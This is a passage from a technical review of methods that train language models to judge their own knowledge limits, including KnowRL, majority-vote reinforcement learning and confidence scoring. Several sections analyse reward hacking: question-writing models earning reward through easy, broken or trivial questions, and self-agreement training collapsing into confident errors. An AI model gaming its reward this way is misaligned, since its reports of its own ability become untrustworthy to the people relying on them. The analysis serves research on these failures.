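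Such training should help if a model's verdicts are mostly right to begin with. Kale and Dhami believe that models already have some ability to judge their limits but apply it inconsistently. Suppose a model judges a certain task correctly 70% of the time. The majority of eight verdicts, with ties broken at random, is then right about 87% of the time, so training the model to agree with its majority would make it more accurate. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 13% of the time, and training would reinforce the mistake.

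Kale and Dhami also see self-knowledge and calibration as separate problems, because a well-calibrated model may still contradict itself about what it can do. The improvement on SelfAware supports their argument more than the self-written test does, because the model wrote neither SelfAware's questions nor its labels.

Progress nearly stopped between iterations 25 and 30. Kale and Dhami suggest that internal self-improvement may have a natural limit, or that going further requires stronger signals. They didn't have the computing power to train for longer, and their other listed limitations are that the models were small and that they used only English. Another possible reason for the plateau is that the reward can't rise above 1, so a model has little left to gain once its verdicts nearly always agree.

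### Does the reward favour better judgement?

A model that calls every task feasible gets the maximum reward every time, and so does one that calls every task infeasible. The reward also doesn't depend on which kind of task the prompt asked for. If the prompt asks for an infeasible task and the model writes an easy translation task instead, then calls that task feasible eight times out of eight, it still earns a reward of 1.

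Training on this reward could destroy useful information about which tasks a model can do. Suppose a model can do 50 of 100 tasks. It gives six "feasible" verdicts out of eight on each task it can do and five out of eight on each task it can't. Its average reward is 0.69. The majority verdict is always "feasible", but the number of "feasible" verdicts separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If training makes every verdict "feasible", the average reward rises to 1, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 because the verdicts no longer distinguish the two groups.

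Something similar happened in early experiments for *SPELL* (2025), which trains a model to write questions about long documents, answer them and verify the answers. When the verifier learned only from its own majority vote, its errors accumulated until it marked every answer as correct. *SPELL* corrected this by aligning the verifier's verdicts with rule-based checks on questions where such checks were possible.

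KnowRL's results on SelfAware suggest that it didn't completely collapse in this way, because a model that treated every question as answerable would have an F1 score of 0 for the unanswerable ones. On the self-written test, however, a model that attempted everything would score 50%, and neither model reached that score even after training. Some of the gain there could come from a growing tendency to call tasks feasible, but that would probably lower the SelfAware score, so it can't easily explain both improvements.

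The self-written test is also very close to the training objective, since both measure whether the model agrees with itself about tasks it wrote. When Tan and colleagues told models to act as experts, the models agreed with themselves more often, but neither their original answers nor their later checks became more accurate. The rise from 34% to 43% in KnowRL could likewise have occurred without the model knowing any more about itself.

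The gain on SelfAware is hard to interpret for a different reason. If Kale and Dhami computed F1 for the unanswerable questions, as Yin and colleagues did, a model that called all 1,000 questions unanswerable would score 66.7. Llama ended 3.6 points below that, and Qwen 1.6 points above it. Llama's rise from 56.1 to 63.1 is what a model flagging questions as unanswerable at random would get by flagging 86% of them instead of 64%. But a model that sorted 63% of each kind correctly would also score about 63, and it would have a real, if modest, ability to tell them apart. Precision and recall would show which explanation is closer, but the results table gives only F1.

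Deng and colleagues' models did better relative to always giving the same answer. Their Llama 2 model beat that baseline by 29 points on the full SelfAware set. The models and prompts differ too much for a close comparison, but a likely reason is that Deng and colleagues labeled each question by how the model had altered it, which gives correct labels more often than a vote would.

### Eight copies of the same verdict?

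KnowRL's appendix lists a temperature of 1 for writing tasks and 0 for judging them, which raises a more basic problem. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so eight verdicts on the same task should be identical apart from rare numerical rounding differences. Nearly every task would then earn a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning needs some outputs to earn more than others, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

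In the main text, Kale and Dhami call the eight verdicts independent, so the appendix may be wrong. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur also set the temperature to 0 when models classified tasks, which made sense because they wanted a single consistent verdict. The setting may have carried over by mistake. Kale and Dhami say they have released their code, so this should be easy to check. If the temperature was 0, the reward in the formula is unlikely to have caused the improvements.

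The example tasks raise doubts about what the models could have learned. Qwen's infeasible example from iteration 25 is a request for a way to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. *Line of Duty* also counts malicious requests as infeasible, but refusing this one would have little to do with a gap in knowledge, since the model could probably write the code.

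Llama's example is a request for the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction, with "irrefutable evidence", which nobody could provide. The feasible examples are translating "The cat sat on the mat" into French and writing a program to solve a sliding puzzle. None of the four tasks tests whether a model has learned a particular fact, such as when a bridge opened.

No one seems to have published a replication of KnowRL, although later work such as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites it. Two unrelated methods are also called KnowRL. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use outside knowledge to train models to be more factual, and *KnowRL: Boosting LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives models hints for reasoning problems.

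### Earning the reward by choosing the questions

A model that writes its own questions can raise its reward by changing the questions or its verdicts. Kale and Dhami describe each update as using tasks and their rewards. If training mainly reinforces the writing of tasks that earned high rewards, the model may learn to write tasks that are easy to agree on without getting better at judging them.

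The idea for KnowRL came from methods for improving reasoning, including SeRL, R-Zero and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025). In the last two, one role writes questions and another tries to solve them, and the solver's majority answer can be used in place of an answer key. According to *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero gives the question writer the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the majority answer. This rewards the writer for questions that the solver finds difficult.

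KnowRL's reward has the opposite effect. It is lowest for a task with four "feasible" and four "infeasible" verdicts, although such a task may well lie near the model's knowledge boundary, and highest for translating a simple sentence. Over time, training should include fewer of the borderline tasks from which the model could learn most about its limits.

Rewarding disagreement can also reward broken questions, because the solver's answers to them disagree too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger outside model, examine 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero then keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. In the fifth round, only 28% of the questions it kept were valid, so the filter had removed a larger share of the valid questions than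 of the invalid ones.

The questions also became repetitive. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 questions from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the model could generate essentially the same question in different words. This comparison split questions of the most common type into 22 groups. KnowRL's overlap filter also compares wording, so it may have the same weakness.

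Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did harm. They trained one copy of a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another copy on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for the copy trained on the original.

Their own method, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty questions. The solver then judges each new question nine times, and the question writer loses reward if most verdicts are "INVALID". This looks a lot like KnowRL, but the solver learned what counts as invalid from labels by GPT-5.6-Sol, and it trains again on some of those examples in every round. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the original model in mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. R-Quest also checks for repeated types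 of problem, so the difference can't be attributed to the outside labels alone.

A more capable question writer could make these problems worse. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent writer could earn the best reward without the solver learning anything useful. In the paper's analysis, the writer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, which the writer could achieve by, for example, asking the solver to guess a number from one to five.

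Using a different model to write the questions removes the incentive for a model to ask itself easy ones. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery*, mentioned earlier for its balanced scoring, does this with a strong model that questions a smaller one. The reward is the change in the entropy of the smaller model's replies from one question to the next:

reward = |E(previous) − E(current)|

A large change suggests that the questions have moved from a subject the model is confident about to one it isn't. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* reports that entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than the alternatives it tested. On three existing datasets, entropy's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, was between 67% and 70%, where labeling every question the same way would get 50%. But the search finds where the model becomes uncertain, which may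 not be where it starts making mistakes. If the model confidently repeats a false date, the method classifies that question as within the model's knowledge.

### How to tell steadier judgements from truer ones

An easy first experiment would be to have the original model and the trained model each judge both its own tasks and the other's. If the original model agrees with itself more on the trained model's tasks than on its own, the tasks have become easier to agree on. If the trained model agrees with itself more on the original model's tasks than the original model does, its judgements have become more consistent.

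Testing whether the judgments are also more accurate requires tasks that neither version of the model wrote and whose results can be checked, such as factual questions with an answer key and programming problems with tests. The set should include many tasks that the models get right only some of the time. Each model would judge every task eight times at a temperature above 0, then attempt it several times in fresh conversations, and the researchers would mark the attempts. *Ask-E* (2026) uses a related approach to assess invented questions, comparing their intended difficulty with how well the target models do on them.

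Before and after training, the researchers would measure the average share of verdicts that match the majority and the AUROC of the "feasible" votes. The AUROC measures how well the votes separate tasks the model can do from tasks it can't. If only the agreement rises, the training has made the judgements more consistent, but if the AUROC rises too, the model has learned something about its limits. The factual questions need a separate score, since a model could improve on the full set just by learning that it does worse at programming than at trivia.

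A third version of the model would help to show how much the majority vote costs. It would train on the same tasks, but with the reward

r(x) = (1 / 8) × Σ 1[yᵢ = z]

where z is "feasible" if the model's marked attempts mostly succeeded and "infeasible" otherwise. In the example of 100 tasks, the five "feasible" verdicts on a task the model can't do would now earn nothing, and the three "infeasible" ones would earn a reward of 3/8. Training would push the model towards the minority verdict, which KnowRL's reward can never do.

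## What happens when self-agreement is the training reward?

KnowRL rewards a model for agreeing with itself about which tasks it can do. More research has rewarded agreement between the answers themselves, mainly in mathematics, to improve reasoning. Accuracy often rises at first and collapses later. During training, the model also loses much of the variation between sampled answers that could have indicated uncertainty.

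### Rewards without an answer key

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model samples several solutions to a problem, and training makes those that match the answer key more probable. Label-free reinforcement learning replaces the key with a signal from the model. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the most common answer among the samples as a pseudo-label. A sample gets a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. On the bridge question, the six replies of 1931 would each get 1, and the three correct replies would get 0.

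Training a model to agree with itself can make it much more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites TTRL's result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where training raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2%. A single answer from the trained model was also right more often than the original model's majority vote.

Other methods reward confidence directly, for example by giving higher rewards to answers with high token probabilities or low entropy. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards have the same basic effect, sharpening, which moves probability onto answers the model already favoured.

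### Why the majority answer takes over

Suppose the majority answer to a question has probability p, and one round of training changes this to q. The average reward is then q, since only majority answers earn anything. Training usually also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. An ideal update would choose q to maximise

q − β × [q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))]

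The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Solving for q gives the formula that He and colleagues derive:

q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, four updates raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and then 0.97. The formula doesn't contain the true answer, so these numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong. For the bridge, four updates would raise the probability of the wrong year, 1931, from 0.60 to 0.99, and the chance that ten replies all give 1931 from 0.6% to 89%.

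He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability, p, converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update raises p. In the limit, the model gives only that answer, though it may still reach it by different lines of reasoning, in their original proportions. With ideal updates, the remaining probability, 1 − p, eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(1/β) with each update.

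The proof also assumes, though the theorem doesn't state it, that each update covers at least some minimum share of the distance to the ideal update. Otherwise, the probability could rise at every step and still level off below 1. The result also depends on measuring the penalty from the current model at each ideal update. If training always measured it from the original model, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64 with β = 1 and above 0.999 with β = 0.1. A fixed reference point therefore preserves the model's uncertainty only if the penalty is strong.

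In a direct test, the researchers trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, drawing 1,024 samples per step. The model was very unsure at first, giving the majority answer to each problem in only 7% to 15% of samples. After 50 steps, it gave that same answer in 98.5% to 99.8% of samples.

Drawing more samples fixes majority votes that go wrong by chance, but not those that go wrong because the model favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine samples is wrong 73% of the time, and a vote of 99 is wrong about 98% of the time.

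### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without chat training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

The researchers tried to prevent this by varying the temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of samples for five label-free rewards. They report a decline in every setting in one passage and in "nearly all settings" in another, though the rewards failed in different ways. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

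| Reward | What earns more | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Token entropy | Low average entropy | The model repeated itself |
| Average log-probability | Tokens that are probable on average | The model repeated itself |
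| Whole-answer probability | A high product of token probabilities | Replies became too short |

The last three failures follow from the reward formulas. When the reward is a product of token probabilities, every extra token lowers it, so short replies score higher. Highly predictable repetition raises the reward when it is an average instead.

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, the team trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes each. These runs rewarded average log-probability instead of majority agreement. In 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model switched answers, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

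Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Majority-vote rewards helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it moved towards a single output. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting they tried. Llama 3.2 3B did benefit from majority-vote rewards, but only after the researchers had trained it on written-out reasoning.

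In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models trained this way ended up giving the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it treats each problem separately, and in it the model settles on its first majority answer to each one.

### Why does the number of problems matter?

He and colleagues also trained the model on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In repeat runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always did on 512. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and found that 512 problems moved it about twice as far from its original probabilities as 32 did.

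*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this in more detail. All the problems share the model's parameters. Some parameter changes affect one problem, while others push every answer in the same direction, for instance by making a particular number more likely regardless of the question. With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training signal, but a shared parameter receives the signal from all of them.

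Training moves the model towards the majority answer for each problem, and once it settles on that answer, it is hard to shift. Meanwhile, a small accidental bias towards one answer across all problems may be growing in the shared parameters. A larger training set slows learning on individual problems but not the growth of the shared bias, so the bias has more time to grow and can eventually override the majority answers to all the problems.

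In a simplified version with two possible answers and three votes per problem, the bias grows while the favoured answers have probabilities below about 0.79. Collapse occurs roughly when

λ² × N × G > 2.6

Here λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G is larger for models that start out less confident. If λ is 0.1 and each favoured answer starts with probability 0.62, G is about 0.51 and the threshold is about 510 problems. Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from simulations, in which the threshold for this case was 536 problems. With more problems than that, agreement rose to nearly 100% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

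The evidence from real networks is more limited. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compare the sums of two groups of digits. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and collapses returned when Ding restored it. But predictions made from the network before training were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so it remains uncertain whether this mechanism explains the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

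### How can wrong votes improve a model?

He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels matched the true answers, yet the model had improved on two sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

Wilson and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the shared parameters. If the errors from 100 wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and their sum is only about 10 times as large as one error, while a useful change common to all 100 problems becomes 100 times as large.

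In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error after correcting for sampling noise. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label had little effect even on its own problem.

The effect of wrong labels depended on whether the errors followed a pattern. When the researchers flipped 30% of the true labels at random, the average update kept its direction, but when they flipped a similar share according to the length of the reply, it pointed slightly away from the correct direction. They expect majority votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions for the same reason.

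Even without such a pattern, true answers worked better than votes over a whole run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors in successive updates also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so they may matter more in longer runs.

This cancellation probably helps little when the model is missing a fact. Training on other problems can improve a skill that many solutions use, such as algebra, and so correct an answer that the vote got wrong, but it can't supply the date a particular bridge opened.

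### What happens to the model's doubts?

In the earlier example of a hundred questions, the model's answers were scattered on 25, and the most common answer to each was wrong. Suppose training on majority votes makes its answers to all 25 unanimous. The majority answer is still right on 60 questions, so a test of majority accuracy would show no harm. But agreement no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.5. If the model abstained whenever its samples disagreed, its errors would rise from the 15 it always repeated to 40, because it would now answer the 25 questions it used to skip.

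Wilson and colleagues observed a milder version of this during training. At the start, the average share of samples that matched the majority answer was 9 percentage points higher than accuracy. Training on majority votes widened the gap to 15 points, so agreement overestimated accuracy by more, even though the model was still improving. Training on true answers left the gap at 9 to 10 points.

A run can also lose this information without collapsing. In the experiment on 32 problems whose majority answers were mostly wrong, agreement rose towards 100% while every pseudo-label was wrong. The model became certain of its mistakes on those problems while improving at mathematics in general. KnowRL's plateau may also reflect growing agreement.

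Methods that prevent collapse don't necessarily preserve a model's uncertainty. Ye and colleagues apply the reward only to the reasoning before the final answer, so training doesn't directly change the answer's tokens. Training was stable, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, close to the 43.9% it reached when trained on true answers. But the method still gives higher rewards to more common answers, so it presumably still reduces the variation between samples. Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across a batch. This kept the small Transformer from giving the same answer to every input, but the network still became confident, and its accuracy fell to chance.

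*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checked answers also raises confidence and worsens overconfidence on mathematics problems, so true labels don't fully solve the problem.

### Rewarding the prediction of agreement

A different reward could use the same samples without encouraging them to agree. The model would answer a question and state a probability q that a fresh sample will match. Let B be 1 if the fresh sample matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let the penalty be (q − B)², as in the Brier score. If the real chance of a match is S, the average penalty is

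(q − S)² + S(1 − S)

When the model answers 1931 to the bridge question, S is 0.6. Stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, stating the real probability gives the best average score. Using this rule as the reward can encourage the model to report S accurately, whereas rewarding agreement encourages it to raise S.

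However, the second term, S(1 − S), also falls to zero if the model always gives the same answer. If training can change the answers as well as the stated probability, the model can lower its penalty by answering 1931 every time and stating 100%. A proper scoring rule alone therefore doesn't preserve the variation in the answers. One solution is to take all the answers from a frozen copy of the original model, so that S stays fixed and only q can improve.

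*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its statements about itself predict its behaviour. In one example, the model's stated rule doesn't predict that it will comply with a request. Training can fix the mismatch by relaxing the rule or by making the model refuse. Both changes make the model more consistent, but only relaxing the rule makes it describe its original behaviour more accurately.

Most of the evidence for proper scoring rules comes from training with an answer key. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score to compare the probabilities a model gives to stated confidence levels from 0 to 100 with whether its answers are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer and reports that this improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

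Replacing the answer key in that combined reward with a fresh sample would bring the original problem back. The model would earn S on average for agreement and lose at least S(1 − S) for its stated probability, so the best it could do is

S − S(1 − S) = S²

This is 0.36 for the bridge question and 1 for a unanimous answer, so training would again reward the model for making its samples agree. Training answers and confidence separately seems safer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also argues for this, since it finds that existing methods that train them together can't fix overconfidence without noticeably reducing accuracy.

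The closest label-free evidence comes from BASC, which trained a separate predictor on matches between a model's answers and left those answers unchanged. Binder and colleagues showed that language models can learn to predict simple properties of their own replies. Together, these results make it plausible that a model can learn to state its own rate of agreement in this way, though neither tested this.

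Even a model that predicted its own agreement perfectly would still be certain of the errors it repeats.

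## How much do outside answers add?

An answer key can reveal that an answer is wrong even if the model gives it every time, which the model's own samples can't do. The best evidence so far suggests that a model trained on these marks can then recognise its errors on questions nobody has marked, but mainly on subjects close to its training questions.

### Adding "I am sure" to an answer

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind. The model answers each training question once, and a program compares its answer with the correct one in the dataset. Each training example then contains the question, the correct answer and either "I am sure", if the model was right, or "I am unsure", if it was wrong. After training, the model answers a new question and then completes a sentence that begins "I am". Because the examples include the correct answers, the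 method teaches both facts and confidence.

The researchers measured average precision, which ranks answers by confidence. For each correct answer, it takes the share of correct answers among those ranked at least as high, then averages these shares. With two right answers and one wrong one, the score is 1 if the wrong answer comes last and 0.58 if it comes first. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the score is roughly the model's accuracy. A higher score can therefore reflect more knowledge as well as better self-knowledge.

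The paper also compares labels from the answer key with self-generated ones. In a variant called R-Tuning-U, the model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7. R-Tuning-U then labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "I am unsure", whether or not those answers were right. The table gives average precision in percent on MMLU and on ParaRel, another set of factual questions.

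| Test questions | 7B model, answer key | 7B model, agreement | 13B model, answer key | 13B model, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 93.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 74.6 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 59.1 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 66.0 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 68.7 | 67.7 | 77.4 | 72.7 |

With a third model of 3 billion parameters included, confidence labels based on agreement scored higher than those based on the answer key in eight of twelve comparisons. Their average lead over all twelve was 0.6 points. The key did best with the largest model on MMLU, where one would expect it to help most, because larger models repeat a bigger share of their errors and multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong. But both versions learned the correct answers from the dataset, so the comparison tests only the confidence labels.

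R-Tuning-U also beat a simpler approach in all twelve comparisons, one that trains a model on the correct answers alone and measures agreement among ten samples for every test question. As with CoKE, learning from many labels seems to work better than applying the same signal to one question at a time, though some of R-Tuning-U's lead came from its more accurate answers.

These experiments used the first LLaMA models, which are now several generations old, but researchers still use the method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose it for its "broad adoption" when testing refusals by models that can consult documents. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) proposes knowledge-weighted fine-tuning for the same purpose.

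### The cost in lost answers

Cheng and colleagues built the "Idk" dataset to teach a model to decline questions. If Llama 2 7B answered a TriviaQA question correctly in all ten attempts, the training reply is one of those correct answers. Otherwise, it is a fixed refusal.

By this strict rule, 45% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known to the model. After training, it answered only 6% of all the questions incorrectly, but it declined 43% of the known ones. The much larger Llama 2 70B wrongly declined 11% of all questions, compared with 19% for the 7B model.

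Preference training raised correct answers from 29% to 39% of all test questions, but lowered justified refusals from 46% to 39%. The researchers first trained the model on half of the dataset and sampled its replies to the other half. They then trained it to prefer a correct answer over a refusal on known questions, and a refusal over a wrong answer on unknown ones.

The paper's main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or refuses when they count as unknown. On TriviaQA, simply telling the model to admit ignorance gave a rate of 67%, and the best training method raised this to 79%. A model that refused every question would have scored 55%. On Natural Questions, which the researchers kept out of training, the best method reached 72%. But 75% of those questions counted as unknown, so refusing every question would have scored higher than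 any trained model. The trained models did refuse questions in the new dataset, but the truthful rate doesn't show that they chose the right ones to refuse.

Labels made for a different model worked less well. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for Mistral 7B or Baichuan2 7B, its truthful rate on TriviaQA fell from 75% to 69% and 62%, respectively. This was probably partly because those datasets contained more refusals, which made Llama 2 decline more often. They didn't train a version on labels based on agreement, so their results can't show how much the answer key added.

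### Using the training text as an answer key

Meta's developers found a cheaper source of outside answers for Llama 3, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes:

1. They take a passage from the model's pretraining data.
2. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage.
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times, and the developers check the answers against the passage.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal to use as the training reply.

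The model supplies the questions, answers and refusals, so the passage is the main outside source of information. Comparing answers with the passage can expose errors that checking for agreement among the model's own answers would miss. If Llama 3 gave 1931 as the bridge's opening year in every sample and the passage gave 1928, the model would learn to decline the question.

But the passage may be wrong. If it also gave 1931, the check would accept the false date. This could easily happen, since the model may have learned the error from a false claim in the training text. The developers acknowledge that pretraining data isn't always correct, so they added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

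### Scoring confidence during reinforcement learning

A refusal label divides questions into two groups, but a scoring rule can teach finer degrees of confidence. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR, has a model reason, answer, discuss its uncertainty and then state a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating confidence p, which earns an average reward of p². It can raise this reward only by choosing answers that are more likely to be right, whereas it can raise the corresponding reward for agreement, S², by repeating a wrong answer.

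Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. With a logarithmic score, the expected reward for a model with a 25% chance of being right is 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31. The model can get 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In a simple guessing task, a model trained with the logarithmic score did this almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy didn't collapse on ordinary questions under the same score.

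In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone and with a separate classifier trained on marked answers. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

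| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same model with a classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy was 1 point lower on HotpotQA and 2 points higher on the other datasets, so its confidence estimates improved with little loss of accuracy. Its advantage over the classifier was greatest on unfamiliar datasets. Discrimination on unfamiliar datasets also improved in experiments with two other models, with AUROC rising from 0.53 to 0.65 for OLMo-2 and from 0.62 to 0.71 for Qwen3.

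The remaining errors are substantial. On HotpotQA, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Training on outside examples may also make a model less accurate in other subjects. For a version trained on mathematics, the researchers first gave the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 44%. The model had often found the right answer and then written an unrelated number as its final reply. When the researchers added a warning about this to the prompt, accuracy returned to 50%.

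*Beyond Binary Rewards* does not compare agreement with the answer key. The closest comparison is by Zollo and colleagues, who found that the answer key helped much more on factual questions than on mathematics.

### What does a model learn from its marks?

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects from physics to philosophy), MedMCQA (medicine), and a program that generates arithmetic problems. Each model made its prediction before answering and wrote out no reasoning for either step.

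Multiple-choice questions let the researchers compute two quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right, but 0.01 if one of the others is. Confident errors therefore best show whether a model's confidence follows its consistency or its accuracy.

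For each model, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and a probe at the end of the network. The training target was always true accuracy, so every label depended on the answer key. They kept whole categories out of training and used them for testing. The medical test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the arithmetic test covered multiplication by a one-digit number. The arithmetic training still included multiplication by larger numbers, so the arithmetic test was much closer to its training questions than the medical test was.

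Before training, the confidence percentages that the models wrote had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and the correlation improved for every model and dataset. The difference doesn't come only from training, because the way of measuring confidence also changed.

The table shows what confidence followed in one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

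| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model predicted high accuracy on many medical questions where its real accuracy was close to zero. It never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although its real accuracy on many questions was lower. Training on an answer key had not taught it to recognise these confident errors.

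The other models showed a similar pattern. On the academic and medical tests, confidence's correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency, while on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on the other two subjects, their confidence also followed consistency instead. For individual questions, confidence was closer to accuracy when the wording and meaning resembled the training questions.

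The models learned to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical datasets, they later learned to predict accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this didn't extend to the held-out categories.

Yax and colleagues distinguish two forms of metacognition, or knowledge about one's own knowledge. In the first-person form, the model detects how concentrated its own answers are, which it can do on any subject. In the third-person form, it learns from how its past answers were graded which questions it tends to get right, as an outside observer could. The third-person form should help only with questions similar to those already graded.

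### Is the signal just a leak from the final layer?

The end of the network directly determines the answer probabilities, so a probe there might pick up output consistency for a trivial reason. To test this, the researchers retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

On medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence still correlated more strongly with consistency (0.88) than with accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, the two correlations were now almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.86. The models could therefore estimate their consistency without the final layers, but their confidence mostly no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

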